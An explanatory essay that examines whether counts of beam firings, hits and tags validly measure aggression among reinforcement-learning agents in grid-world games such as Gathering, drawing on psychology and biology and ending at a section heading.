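# Beam and zap counts as measures of aggression in grid-world games

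## The games, the beam and what is being counted

A grid-world game is a simulated world of square cells. One or more computer-controlled players, called agents, move through it one cell at a time and collect things that earn points. Researchers use these games to study how several learning agents behave towards one another, because the rules are short and the computer can log every action. In many of the games, agents can fire a beam, and an agent it hits may lose points or drop out of play for a while. Researchers count how often agents fire and commonly treat the count as a measure of aggression.

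The practice of counting beams as a measure of aggression began with Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained pairs of agents to gather apples and found that the agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a knocked-out rival stayed out longer. Games of this family are still in use. *SocialJax* (2025) is a suite of them with its own metrics for cooperative and competitive behaviour, and it uses the definition of the underlying problem from the 2017 paper and a 2018 successor.

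### Apples, cells and a beam

In the 2017 game, Gathering, two players collect apples, the only prize. A player who collects an apple receives a reward of 1, and the apple disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps, called the respawn time. Each play of the game, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, a player takes one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire the beam.

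Each agent receives an image of only part of the map, a window 21 cells wide that reaches 15 cells ahead of it, so it cannot see a rival approaching from behind. The image shows the agent in blue and its opponent in red.

The beam runs in a straight line in the direction the agent faces. The first hit on the rival does not change the score. A second hit tags the rival, who leaves the game for a set number of steps (the removal time) and then returns. Neither agent gains or loses points for the tag itself. The shooter has the apples to itself while the rival is gone, and Leibo and colleagues state that competition over the apples is the only possible motive for tagging. Firing has a small disadvantage, because it uses a step the agent could have spent walking towards an apple. In other games a hit has a different consequence, such as a loss of points. Some authors use the term "zapping", which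 can mean either the firing or the hit.

Suppose an agent in a game of this kind fires five times. Three of the beams cross empty cells and two hit the rival, who drops out and misses 25 steps of picking. The agent's aggression could be measured as five beams, two hits or 25 lost steps.

### How an agent comes to fire

Nobody programs the agent to shoot. It learns by reinforcement, which is to say by trial and error with a number attached: the agent acts, the game returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The rule that takes the agent from what it currently sees to what it does next is its policy. The quantity that training pushes upward is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, and in most such work later rewards weigh less than early ones. Researchers call this discounting, and write it as

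$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 as their default. At that rate an apple 25 steps further off counts for about 0.78 of an apple now, and one 100 steps further off for about 0.37. Discounting bears on the beam because tagging pays late. The shooter gives up a few steps at once and gets its extra apples, if there are any, during the rival's absence.

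Each agent in the 2017 experiments used a small neural network to estimate, from the current picture, the discounted return expected from each of the eight actions. Most of the time the agent took the action with the highest estimate, including when that action was firing the beam.

An agent can only find out what the beam is worth by trying it, so training includes exploration, the deliberate use of random actions. In the 2017 set-up, every action was random at the start of training, and the random share fell steadily to one in ten. A random action was equally likely to be any of the eight available. An agent that stayed in play for a whole episode would therefore fire about 125 times by chance at the start of training and 12 or 13 times by chance at the end, regardless of what its rival did.

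Agents also have to learn the rules by exploring. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a varied suite of such games and states that agents are not given the rules and must discover them. Gathering's agents are in much the same position, with pixels and rewards to learn from. An agent starts with no information that the beam removes players. It may later learn to fire when red is in front of it because firing at red has tended to be followed by more apples. It also does not reason about what the other agent is learning. In the 2017 design, each agent treats the other player as part of a changing environment.

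### The dilemma, and where the word "aggressive" came in

Researchers built Gathering to study social dilemmas, situations in which each party has a reason to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. The textbook version is a single choice between cooperating and defecting, with four possible payoffs. Two cooperators get $R$ each, and two defectors get $P$ each. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector $T$. The game is a social dilemma if

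$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if in addition either $T > R$ or $P > S$. The first of these last two conditions is greed: exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with one. The second is fear: if the other side is going to defect, it is better to defect as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$, all the inequalities hold, greed and fear included.

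In a grid world, cooperation and defection are properties of a whole policy rather than single actions. They are spread over hundreds of steps and come in degrees. To apply the inequalities, a researcher has to sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones, using a number that measures the policy and two thresholds on that number. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither.

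Leibo and colleagues measured aggression in Gathering by beam use. They reasoned that a defecting policy is intuitively an aggressive one, meaning one that frequently tries to tag the rival, so the tendency to use the beam can measure how aggressive a policy is. They counted beam actions, divided the count by the time both players were in the game, and labelled the result "aggressiveness".

This is a reasonable way to sort policies, and the greed and fear in the game are easy to see, since an agent can take out its rival and have all the apples, or be taken out itself. But calling a firing an attempt to tag assumes that the agent meant to hit its rival. One of the paper's illustrations shows the blue player directing its beam at the place where apples grow back, while the red player approaches from the south. The blue player may be guarding its patch, firing too early or acting at random,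 and the count goes up by one in each case.

### Four readings of one scene

Papers in this literature, and people discussing them, use "aggression" to mean at least four different things, and we would judge the scene with the five firings differently under each one.

Counting firings gives a total of five. This count is the easiest to get, because the log lists every action and we don't need to know where the rival was standing.

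Counting hits gives two. The count depends on the rival's position and the agent's skill, so an agent that aims badly scores lower than one that aims well, even if both fire the same number of shots.

The third reading is harm, meaning the reward the victim loses compared with some stated alternative course of events. In the scene, the rival misses 25 steps, but we aren't told how many apples it would have picked in that time. If the shooter would otherwise have stood idle and the rival would have picked one apple every five steps, the rival lost five apples. If the shooter would have been picking too, and the competition would have cut the rival to one apple every ten steps, the rival lost only two and a half on average. Anyone who reports a harm therefore has to say which alternative they are using for comparison.

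Small changes to the scene can make these three numbers differ. The figures below are invented, and in all of them an undisturbed rival picks one apple every five steps when apples are available.

| What happens | Firings | Hits | Apples the rival loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene as told | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| The same, but there is nothing ripe to pick during those 25 steps | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All five beams miss and the rival carries on picking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
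| All five beams miss, but the rival spends ten steps dodging | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent fires only twice and hits both times | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first four rows have the same firing count, but their losses range from zero to five apples. In the last row, the count falls by more than half while the loss stays the same. Counts and losses may well rise and fall together across thousands of episodes in real experiments, but the definitions do not guarantee this, so it needs to be checked for each game.

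The fourth reading has no column, because nothing in the log corresponds to it. It is the question of what the firing was for.

### What psychologists mean by aggression

The fourth reading is the usual one in psychology. Noba's teaching module *Aggression and Violence* uses Baron and Richardson's 1994 definition, "any behavior intended to harm another person who does not want to be harmed". *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour directed at another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm. The perpetrator must also believe that the behaviour will harm the target and that the target is motivated to avoid it. Accidental harm and a dentist's drilling therefore do not count as aggression.

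Anderson and Huesmann (2003), in *Human Aggression*, state that an act can be aggressive even if the harm doesn't actually happen. If the agent in the scene aimed all five beams at the rival, all five were acts of aggression, including the three that missed, so the firing count is correct and the hit count is too low. If the agent was firing at random, none of the five was an act of aggression, regardless of what the rival lost.

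An older tradition leaves intent out. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Support for Collective Violence* quotes the definition that the psychologist Arnold Buss made standard, "a response that delivers noxious stimuli to another organism", which fits hits much better than firings. (By that test the scene contains two aggressive acts, or perhaps one, since a first hit in Gathering does the rival no harm.) In *The Psychology of Aggression*, Buss (1961) gave two reasons for the omission. Intent implies a purpose directed at a future goal, which had no place in his behaviourist approach, and it is a private event that is hard to tie to anything observable. He allowed that intent might be inferred from an organism's history of reinforcement. If the victim's flight has regularly rewarded an attack, one could speak of an "intent to cause flight". But he thought the inference superfluous and preferred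 to study the relation between the behaviour and its consequences directly.

His suggestion is more practical for trained agents than for people. A researcher can keep an agent's entire reward history, and can rerun training with the removal time set to zero to see whether the agent still learns to fire. That would be decent evidence about what the firing is for, at least in Buss's thin sense of "for". A count from a single condition can't show this.

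Psychologists also divide aggression by its ultimate goal. Hostile aggression is traditionally described as angry, impulsive and aimed at making the victim suffer, while instrumental aggression is a means to something else. In Anderson and Bushman's comparison, assault and robbery both involve an immediate intent to harm, but the robber mainly wants the money. Gathering rewards agents only for collecting apples, so hitting a rival benefits the shooter only by leaving it more apples to collect. Firing the beam is therefore instrumental aggression, if it is aggression at all.

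The psychological definition requires even the robber to know that he is harming someone, and this requirement fits the 2017 agents poorly. It is hard to say what in a network that outputs eight numbers would amount to a belief that the other player is worse off and would rather not be. Leibo and colleagues took their model to address only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises from habit rather than conscious deliberation. Anderson and Huesmann note that aggression can also become automatic in people who often use it to get what they value. But even then they require an intention to harm as the immediate goal, and a beam count does not show that an agent with a habit of firing has that intention.

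Counting button presses has a respectable precedent in research on people. In the Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm, a laboratory game, a participant can press one button to earn points worth money or another to take points from an opponent, who is in fact fictitious. *Anger and aggression in borderline personality disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* used the number of presses on the second button to measure aggression, which appears similar to counting beams.

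Two conditions in the human game support interpreting button presses as aggression. The experimenters tell participants what the button does. *Cerebellar Asymmetry of Motivational Direction* also describes a version in which participants could not keep the points they took, and gives this as the reason for regarding the taking as behaviour intended to harm. Gathering meets neither condition, since its agents start with no knowledge of what the beam does and a successful tag can get the shooter more apples. The human game also measures intent to harm without a real victim, whereas Gathering has a real second player whose losses can be counted whether or not the first player intended them.

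The 2017 measure starts from the count of five. How well does that count reflect the number of apples the rival lost, or an intention to make the rival lose them?

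## How scarcity and longer removal raised beam use in Gathering

If agents fire the beam to get a rival away from the apples, they should fire more when the rival's absence is worth more to them. Leibo and colleagues tested roughly this by training pairs of agents in many versions of Gathering, which differed in how scarce apples were and how long the beam removed a rival. They then recorded how often the trained agents fired.

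The two numbers were the respawn time of the apples, which is longer where apples are scarcer, and the removal time of a tagged player. The other rules stayed the same. Training lasted 40 million steps, the equivalent of 40,000 episodes. For each version they then calculated the beam-use rate, meaning beam actions per step with both players in the game. (That denominator and the random firings left over from exploration can both distort the rate.)

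Agents fired the beam more often in versions where apples grew back slowly or a tagged rival stayed out for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

Leibo and colleagues describe the joint effect in two slightly different ways. In their main text, agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce *or* removal was long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful *or* removal was short. A game with scarce apples and short removal fits both descriptions. In the caption to their plot, they instead attribute aggression to scarcity combined with costly conflict, meaning long removal. The caption is probably the better guide, because removing a rival for longer helps the shooter little unless apples are also scarce.

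### Reading the two axes

For the second finding, Leibo and colleagues varied how long a rival was gone after being tagged, not how easy it was to knock out. A tag took two hits in every version, and the beam worked the same way throughout.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) gives some evidence on a separate question, how the strength of an attack affects how often agents use it. In that simulation, a full-strength attack immediately killed any agent within reach. Halving the damage considerably reduced both attacks per agent and kills per attack, and the population grew larger. Cutting the damage to a quarter made little further difference. Unlike Gathering, that simulation had real deaths and a changing population, so we can't infer from it what would happen in Gathering if a tag took three hits.

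Agents fired more as the removal time rose. A longer removal penalizes the tagged agent but gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues' name for the removal time, "conflict-cost", is therefore confusing, because it sounds like a deterrent to fighting.

The label on the respawn axis can also mislead. Leibo and colleagues label the respawn time "abundance" in the plot that varies both numbers, but "scarcity" in their later plots comparing different kinds of agent. "Scarcity" is correct, since apples get scarcer as the respawn time grows. A reader who takes "abundance" literally will get the main result backwards.

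The summary for lay readers, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), avoids this problem but omits removal time, one of the two variables in the experiment. It describes how agents coexisted peacefully when apples were plentiful and turned to tagging as apples became scarce. It also refers to "tagging" behaviour, although the paper counted beam firings, which include misses.

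### Why a tag pays

The agents learned by a method called deep Q-learning. If $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the return from action $a$ when the agent sees picture $s$, training nudged that estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the next picture, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one made one step later.

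The shot that completes a tag earns no reward, so $r$ is zero, and any value the beam has for the agent comes from the apples that follow. The next picture has no rival in it, and if such pictures have usually led to more apples, the network's estimate for that picture is high. The bracketed term is then positive, and the estimate for firing goes up.

The number of apples an agent picks after tagging its rival depends on how scarce apples are and how long the rival is removed. For a rough calculation, suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every five steps, including walking time. Tagging the rival takes five steps, during which the agent picks nothing. When both agents are in play, they share the supply equally, up to the most that each can pick. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out discounting and the chance of being tagged in return.

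| Supply of apples | Cost of the five steps | Extra apples from 25 steps alone | Extra apples from 5 steps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two every 5 steps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One every 5 steps | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| One every 50 steps | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In the top row there are enough apples for both agents to pick as fast as they can walk, so removing the rival gains nothing, however long it stays out. Leibo and colleagues report the same thing at the abundant end of their experiment, where apples came back faster than an agent could collect them and no agent learned to attack. In the middle row apples are scarce enough that the shooter benefits from being alone, and it benefits for as long as the rival is out. Five steps alone only make up for what it lost by tagging, while 25 steps return five times that amount.

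Beam use therefore rose both when apples were scarcer and when removal lasted longer, as we would expect if agents were competing for apples. This is decent evidence that much of the firing served to get apples, in the thin sense of "served" that Buss allowed. The pattern would be hard to explain if firing were just noise. But the experiment shows this for the average over trained agents in each version of the game, and any particular beam could still have been random.

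### Patience, memory and aim

Leibo and colleagues also kept the game fixed and varied the agents' discount factor, the store of past experience each agent learned from, and the size of the network. All three affected how much the agents fired.

Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, fired more. The paper's explanation is that tagging brings a benefit only after a delay. The middle row of the table illustrates the size of this effect, because each step alone gains exactly as much as each step of tagging loses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the five steps spent tagging lose the equivalent of 4.9 steps of picking now, and the 25 steps alone that follow gain about 21. With a factor of 0.9 (chosen here for illustration), the loss is about 4.1 and the gain about 5.5, so tagging is barely worthwhile. Extending the removal to 100 steps raises the gain from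 21 to about 60 with the higher factor, but only from 5.5 to 5.9 with the lower one. If this explanation is right, removal time should affect firing much less in agents with a low discount factor.

Agents fired less when they had a larger store of experience. Each agent kept a record of recent steps and trained on random samples from it, discarding the oldest entries as new ones arrived. The default store held 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes, and the larger one held a million. According to Leibo and colleagues, more experience of the other player helps an agent avoid being tagged more than it helps it aim. Presumably firing then earns less reward, because the target avoids the beam more often.

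This makes it harder to interpret beam use as aggressiveness. Both players in the second group had become better at dodging, and they may have fired less only because their shots were more likely to miss, which would not clearly make them more peaceful.

Agents with larger networks fired more, and according to the lay summary, this held at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of aiming. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but tagging that player requires finding it, lining up with it and hitting it twice, which a small network may be unable to learn.

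Larger networks seem to help agents learn whichever behaviour is harder, which in Gathering is attacking. A second game, Wolfpack, supports this explanation. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperating is harder to learn than hunting alone because the wolves have to coordinate. Larger networks made the wolves more cooperative, so increasing network size doesn't simply make agents more aggressive.

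I find this explanation plausible, though a count of firings is a poor way to test it.

Better aim could just as easily lower the count, since an accurate agent needs two beams for a tag and a clumsy one may need ten. Better aim would raise the count only if clumsy agents had mostly stopped firing because they gained too little from it. A record of hits per firing would test this, because if aim is the reason, larger networks should hit with a greater share of their beams. Either way, the beam-use rate depends on an agent's ability as well as its incentives, so a low rate in a small network may be a sign of incompetence.

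### From policies to a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues still had to show that Gathering satisfies the social dilemma inequalities for $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. Their formal definition sorts policies into cooperators and defectors by thresholds on aggressiveness, but in the experiment they sorted policies by the version of the game used in training. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removal were the cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removal were the defectors.

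They then drew one cooperator and one defector for each player and matched them against each other, an episode at a time. The rewards went into the cells of a two-by-two table. They repeated the draw until the averages settled, and did this for each combination of respawn time and removal time. A table might look like this, with invented numbers for the apples that the row player collects:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
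|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 60 ($R$) | 20 ($S$) |
| **Player defects** | 80 ($T$) | 40 ($P$) |

This table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the rival does, but two defectors get 40 each, while two cooperators get 60 each. Most of the Gathering tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, though some tables did not meet the conditions. Leibo and colleagues explain the fear, $P > S$, by noting that two defectors tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone, whereas a cooperator facing a defector never does.

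These tables do not prove that beam use measures defection, because the sorting of policies partly assumes it. Leibo and colleagues took their defectors from the versions with scarce apples and long removal times because agents there fired often. They then counted any policy from those versions as a defector, whatever its own firing rate.

The entries in the table are apple counts, though, and the sorting did not guarantee how they would turn out. In the invented table, a cooperator collects 60 apples against another cooperator and 20 against a defector. The difference, $R - S$, is the victim's loss compared with a stated alternative, which is a sensible way to measure harm. Wherever $R > S$ held, the policies from the high-firing versions left a cooperative opponent worse off on average.

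The table doesn't show how much of that loss the beam caused. An agent trained where apples were scarce may also have learned to reach them faster, and would then take apples from its rival without using the beam. At least one of the two policies in a mixed match was also playing under conditions it had not trained in. Replaying the same matches with the beam switched off would show whether $S$ rises to the level of $R$. Validating the count itself would require testing many policies with different firing rates to see whether the rival's losses rise with the rate.

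*OpenSocialJax* (2026) avoids the circularity by fixing the roles in advance. Its experimenters told some of five language-model agents to care about the whole group and the others to care only about themselves, then compared payoffs as the number of cooperators went from none to five. Both of its environments met the conditions for a social dilemma. Because the roles were not assigned by counting behaviour, this is cleaner evidence about the incentives in a game, but it does not help answer the question about beams.

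A payoff table also doesn't show how hard it is to aim. Gathering and Wolfpack both produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet a larger network changed behaviour in opposite directions in the two games. This is a good reason to study whole policies, and Leibo and colleagues regard it as the main one.

### The peak that biologists expect

A common answer in biology to the question of when animals should fight over food differs from the Gathering result. Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, argued that natural selection favours aggression when competition is intense and the animal can defend the resource without using too much time and energy. He called this second condition economic defendability. Cormorants that feed at sea can't defend their feeding grounds, even when food is scarce, so they defend only a small area around the nest. Sage grouse could defend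 food for their young, but they would gain nothing by doing so because food is plentiful.

Later researchers predicted from this kind of reasoning that defence should peak at an intermediate level of food. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014) give the usual explanation in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*. When food is very scarce, an animal needs such a large area to feed itself that it can't keep others out. When food is very abundant, chasing others away wastes energy and may expose the animal to predators.

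In *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila*, fighting between pairs of male fruit flies increased as the food patch grew from nothing to 707 square millimetres, then declined as the patch grew to 2,376. Grant, Girard and colleagues (2002), in *Influence of food abundance on competitive aggression in juvenile convict cichlids*, varied the amount of food to test for the same pattern in fish. Few studies document both the rise and the decline, and many record only the decline in aggression as food increases.

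Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003) write in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context* that resource defence theory typically predicts that aggression peaks at intermediate food abundance, while game-theoretic models predict that it declines steadily as food becomes more abundant. They built a model to reconcile the two, and it also predicted that aggression always decreases as food patches become denser. The Gathering results fit the game-theoretic prediction, since agents used the beam more when food was scarcer.

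The rules of Gathering may explain why. Slow respawn makes apples appear less often, but they still grow back in the same places, so scarcity doesn't force an agent to defend more ground. One tag removes the rival from the entire map. The only direct loss from firing the beam is a step of picking, which is worth less as apples get scarcer. In the bottom two rows of the earlier table, the supply falls to a tenth, but 25 steps without the rival still gain the agent five times what it gives up to make the tag.

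A fixed penalty for tagging changes this. Suppose the shooter also loses 0.3 of an apple with each tag, as a bird uses energy in a chase. With a 25-step removal, the shooter loses a net 1.3 apples in the top row, gains 1.7 in the middle row and loses 0.1 in the bottom row. Tagging is then worthwhile only in the middle row, which matches the biologists' dome. Some later games do penalize beam use, so beam counts in those games may not keep rising with scarcity. Scarcity may increase aggression in Gathering largely because attackers there lose so little by attacking.

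### Later uses of the game

No one appears to have independently repeated the 2017 experiment across its range of respawn and removal times. Later researchers have mostly used Gathering at one fixed setting to study other questions.

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) uses Gathering to evaluate a learning method, with apples returning after 40 steps and tagged players after 20. It describes a defecting policy as one that frequently *tags* its rival, whereas Leibo and colleagues counted beams. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which studies agents whose policies a language model writes, has both apples and tagged players return after 25 steps, on a map with about 120 places for apples. The map could therefore supply up to 4.8 apples per step, and each player can pick at most one. With only two players there would be little reason to attack, so a low beam count at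 this setting could reflect only the abundance of apples.

The name "Gathering" does not always refer to the same game. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses it for a game in which apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and overpicking can reduce the supply to nothing. Those are the rules of the commons game, in which players partly cause the scarcity themselves. In the original study of the commons game, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents at first found no benefit in tagging and gave it up, but later tagged one another even when apples were more abundant.

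Repeating the original experiment need not take long. HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, a free software version in the style of Gathering, comes with a simple agent that retrains in a couple of minutes. Logging hits and the victim's lost apples alongside beam firings would also show whether the three rise together as apples become scarce.

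## Turning firings into a rate

Leibo and colleagues calculate the beam-use rate by dividing the number of beam actions by the number of steps in which both players were in the game. A researcher could instead count hits, or divide by every step of the episode. As the removal time gets longer, an agent whose behavior stays the same can seem to become more aggressive, less aggressive or neither, depending only on which fraction the researcher uses.

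### Firings, hits and tags

For one agent in one episode, let $F$ be the number of its beam actions, $H$ the number of times its beam reaches another player, and $K$ the number of times it removes one. If $D$ is the number of steps the researcher divides by, then

$$\text{firing rate} = \frac{F}{D}, \qquad \text{hit rate} = \frac{H}{D}, \qquad \text{tag rate} = \frac{K}{D}.$$

If a game has several other players and the log records the target of each hit, the researcher can also split $H$ into $H_1 + H_2 + \dots$, with one term for each possible victim.

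$F$ includes misses, while $H$ depends on the agent's aim. Their ratio, $H/F$, is the share of beams that hit, so the two are more useful together. $K$ is closest to the victim's loss in Gathering, but it leaves out any attack that stopped one hit short.

The number of hits needed to tag, or remove, a player depends on the game's rules. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained agents in two grid-world games with beams. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that regrow only near other apples, and one hit removes a player for 50 steps. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to take each other's flag, and removing an opponent takes three hits. Twelve hits could therefore mean twelve removals in HarvestPatch, six in Gathering and four in Capture the Flag.

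The word "tag" also changes meaning between these games. In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues write that an opponent "tags" a player each time its beam takes away one of the player's three units of health, and that the player is "tagged out" when none are left. In Gathering, a tagged player is removed from the game. Comparing tag counts from the two papers could therefore mean comparing hits with removals.

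Splitting hits by target matters only when there are at least three players. If an agent in HarvestPatch makes ten hits, it may have hit each of the other five players twice or one player ten times, and $H$ is the same in both cases. A count by target would distinguish an agent that fires at whoever is nearby from one that keeps attacking the same player, but it would not explain why the agent attacks.

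Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which four players compete for apples and can zap one another. They read the zaps from events the game produces for each target, so each recorded zap is a hit. Each player's objective for an episode is to collect at least one apple and never be zapped. The most successful player they report met this objective in about 82% of test episodes.

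This measure describes what happened to the victim, and it is coarse. It excludes beams that miss, and an episode fails the objective after one zap just as it would after twenty. The remaining 18% of episodes combine two kinds of failure, since the player may have been zapped or may have found no apple. The event record could support a much finer count.

### Which steps to divide by

There are three plausible denominators. One is $T$, all the steps in the episode. Another is $B$, the steps in which both players are in the game, which Leibo and colleagues used. The last is $R$, the steps in which the rival stands where the beam could reach it. For firings, the corresponding rates are

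$$\frac{F}{T}, \qquad \frac{F}{B}, \qquad \frac{F_R}{R},$$

where $F_R$ counts only the firings made during the steps in $R$.

Dividing by $T$ is easy, but $T$ includes steps when there was nobody to attack and steps when the agent was out of the game. Dividing by $B$ excludes both, which is presumably why Leibo and colleagues chose it. Dividing by $R$ comes closest to measuring whether an agent shoots when it has the chance, but it requires both players' positions, the direction the agent faces and the shape of the beam. It also doesn't reflect how the chance arose, so an agent that chases its rival across the map can have the same rate as one that fires only when the rival walks past.

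The middle formula is also ambiguous because an agent can fire while its rival is out of the game. If $F$ includes those firings but $B$ excludes the steps in which they occurred, the numerator and denominator cover different time steps.

Random exploration shows how much this can matter. With one action in ten random and eight actions to choose from, as at the end of the 2017 training, an agent that never chose to fire would still fire on

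$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{8} = 1.25\%$$

of its steps, or 12.5 times in 1,000. Suppose its rival is out for half of the episode. If all 12.5 firings count, the rate is 12.5 divided by 500 shared steps, or 2.5%. If only the firings in shared steps count, there are about 6.25 of them and the rate is 1.25%. Longer removal has doubled the measured rate in the first calculation, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

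The 2017 paper does not make clear which calculation applies. Leibo and colleagues write that they counted beam actions "during a time horizon", but they don't say whether they included solo firings or whether exploration was still on when they measured the rate.

Switching exploration off would remove the random firings, but an agent might still fire when it is alone. A rival that has left the game looks the same to the agent as one standing out of view, so an agent that has learned to guard an apple patch by firing across it may keep doing so with no rival present.

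### One agent, four rates

A fuller example shows how each denominator affects the measured firing rate of an agent that fires deliberately. All the figures are invented except the 1.25% rate of chance firing. The rival is within reach of the beam for 10 of every 50 shared steps. The agent fires deliberately on 20% of those 10 steps (two shots) and by chance on 1.25% of the other 40 (half a shot on average). Both aimed shots hit, so the rival goes out once every 50 shared steps. While the rival is out, the agent fires only by chance.

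The agent behaves in exactly this way in every row of the table. Only the removal time changes.

| Removal time | All steps | Shared steps, solo firings counted | Shared steps, solo firings left out | Steps with the rival in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4.7% | 5.1% | 5% | 20% |
| 25 steps | 3.8% | 5.6% | 5% | 20% |
| 100 steps | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 20% |

A researcher who divided by all steps would conclude that longer removal makes agents more peaceful. One who divided by shared steps but counted solo firings would conclude the opposite. In that case the rate follows a simple formula,

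$$\text{measured rate} = q + c\,\frac{N}{m},$$

where $q$ is the firing rate while both players are present, $c$ is the firing rate while the agent is alone, $N$ is the removal time and $m$ is the number of shared steps per tag. With $q$, $c$ and $m$ fixed, the measured rate rises in a straight line as removal gets longer.

The distortion runs in the same direction as the 2017 finding that agents fired more when removal was longer, so it could have made that effect look larger than it was. It probably didn't create the effect. An agent that never tags its rival is never alone, so its rate isn't inflated. Even in the table, making removal twenty times as long raises the rate by less than 50%. The finding about scarce apples is less likely to be distorted, because slower apple respawn doesn't by itself keep anyone out of the game for longer. It could still be somewhat distorted if scarcity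 led agents to tag more often. Leibo and colleagues don't give the numbers of solo firings and shared steps needed to calculate the size of the distortion.

The alternating tags they describe between two defectors would cause less distortion. If each player is out for a quarter of the episode, and never at the same time, each has 750 steps in which to fire by chance, and both are in play for 500 of those steps. Counting solo firings then gives a chance rate of about 1.9% instead of 2.5%.

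Chance firings also shrink the differences between agents, even when the denominator is right. Suppose two agents would fire on 1% and 4% of their steps without exploration. If one action in ten is random, their rates become 2.15% and 4.85%, so the second agent seems to fire only 2.3 times as often as the first, instead of four times. The rate of chance firings varies between projects, so identical agents could have different reported rates. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, the random share of actions fell to 3% with the same number of actions, so an agent would fire by chance on about 0.4% of its steps.

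Researchers must also choose whether to average the rates from each episode or divide total firings by total shared steps. Suppose an agent fires ten times in an episode with 100 shared steps and ten times in one with 900. The two rates are 10% and 1.1%, which average 5.6%, while dividing the totals gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The gap is widest where removal is long and agents tag often, because some episodes then have very few shared steps, and a few beams in one of them can produce a very high rate.

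### How the game code changes the count

Games also differ in what happens when an agent chooses to fire. In HarvestPatch, the beam has a cooldown of four steps. If an agent chooses the beam again during that time, the game treats the choice as standing still. The choice would appear as a firing in a log of chosen actions but not in a log of beams on the map.

The cooldown limits high firing rates much more than low ones. If an agent chooses the beam on a share $a$ of its steps, and each firing blocks the next four, the share of steps on which a beam appears is

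$$f = \frac{a}{1 + 4a}.$$

An agent that chooses the beam on 10% of steps fires on about 7% of steps. One that chooses it on half of steps fires on about 17%, so choosing the beam five times as often produces only 2.3 times as many beams. An agent that always chose the beam would fire on 20% of steps. Capture the Flag has a cooldown of three steps, so an agent there can fire on at most 25% of steps.

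Counting choices to fire instead of beams can inflate the count with choices that can't hit anyone. During the cooldown, choosing to fire has the same result as choosing to stand still, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other, and some agents may choose to fire.

The size and shape of the beam affect how often it hits. In HarvestPatch, the beam is three cells wide and three long, so it covers nine cells. The game used in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* has a beam five cells wide and 20 long, which covers 100. On the same open map, a random shot from the larger beam would be about eleven times as likely to hit a randomly placed player. A wide beam might also hit two players at once, so hits could outnumber firings in a crowded game.

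A seemingly minor rule can greatly change the outcome. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* started from HumanCompatibleAI's free version of Gathering, in which two agents could tag each other in the same step. Some trained agents repeatedly locked each other out, so neither could collect any apples. The researchers treated this as an error in the game and removed it.

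Before the fix, such a pair would have produced strange rates. One hit removes a player for 25 steps in that game. If both players return together and each time hit each other in the first step they share, each fires once every 26 steps, or about 38 times in a 1,000-step episode. That is 3.8% of all steps, which is lower than the rate in the top row of the earlier table, but 100% of shared steps. Neither player gets an apple. Anyone who uses this software to repeat the 2017 experiment should first check whether their copy still allows two players to tag each other at once.

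### The same problem in human experiments

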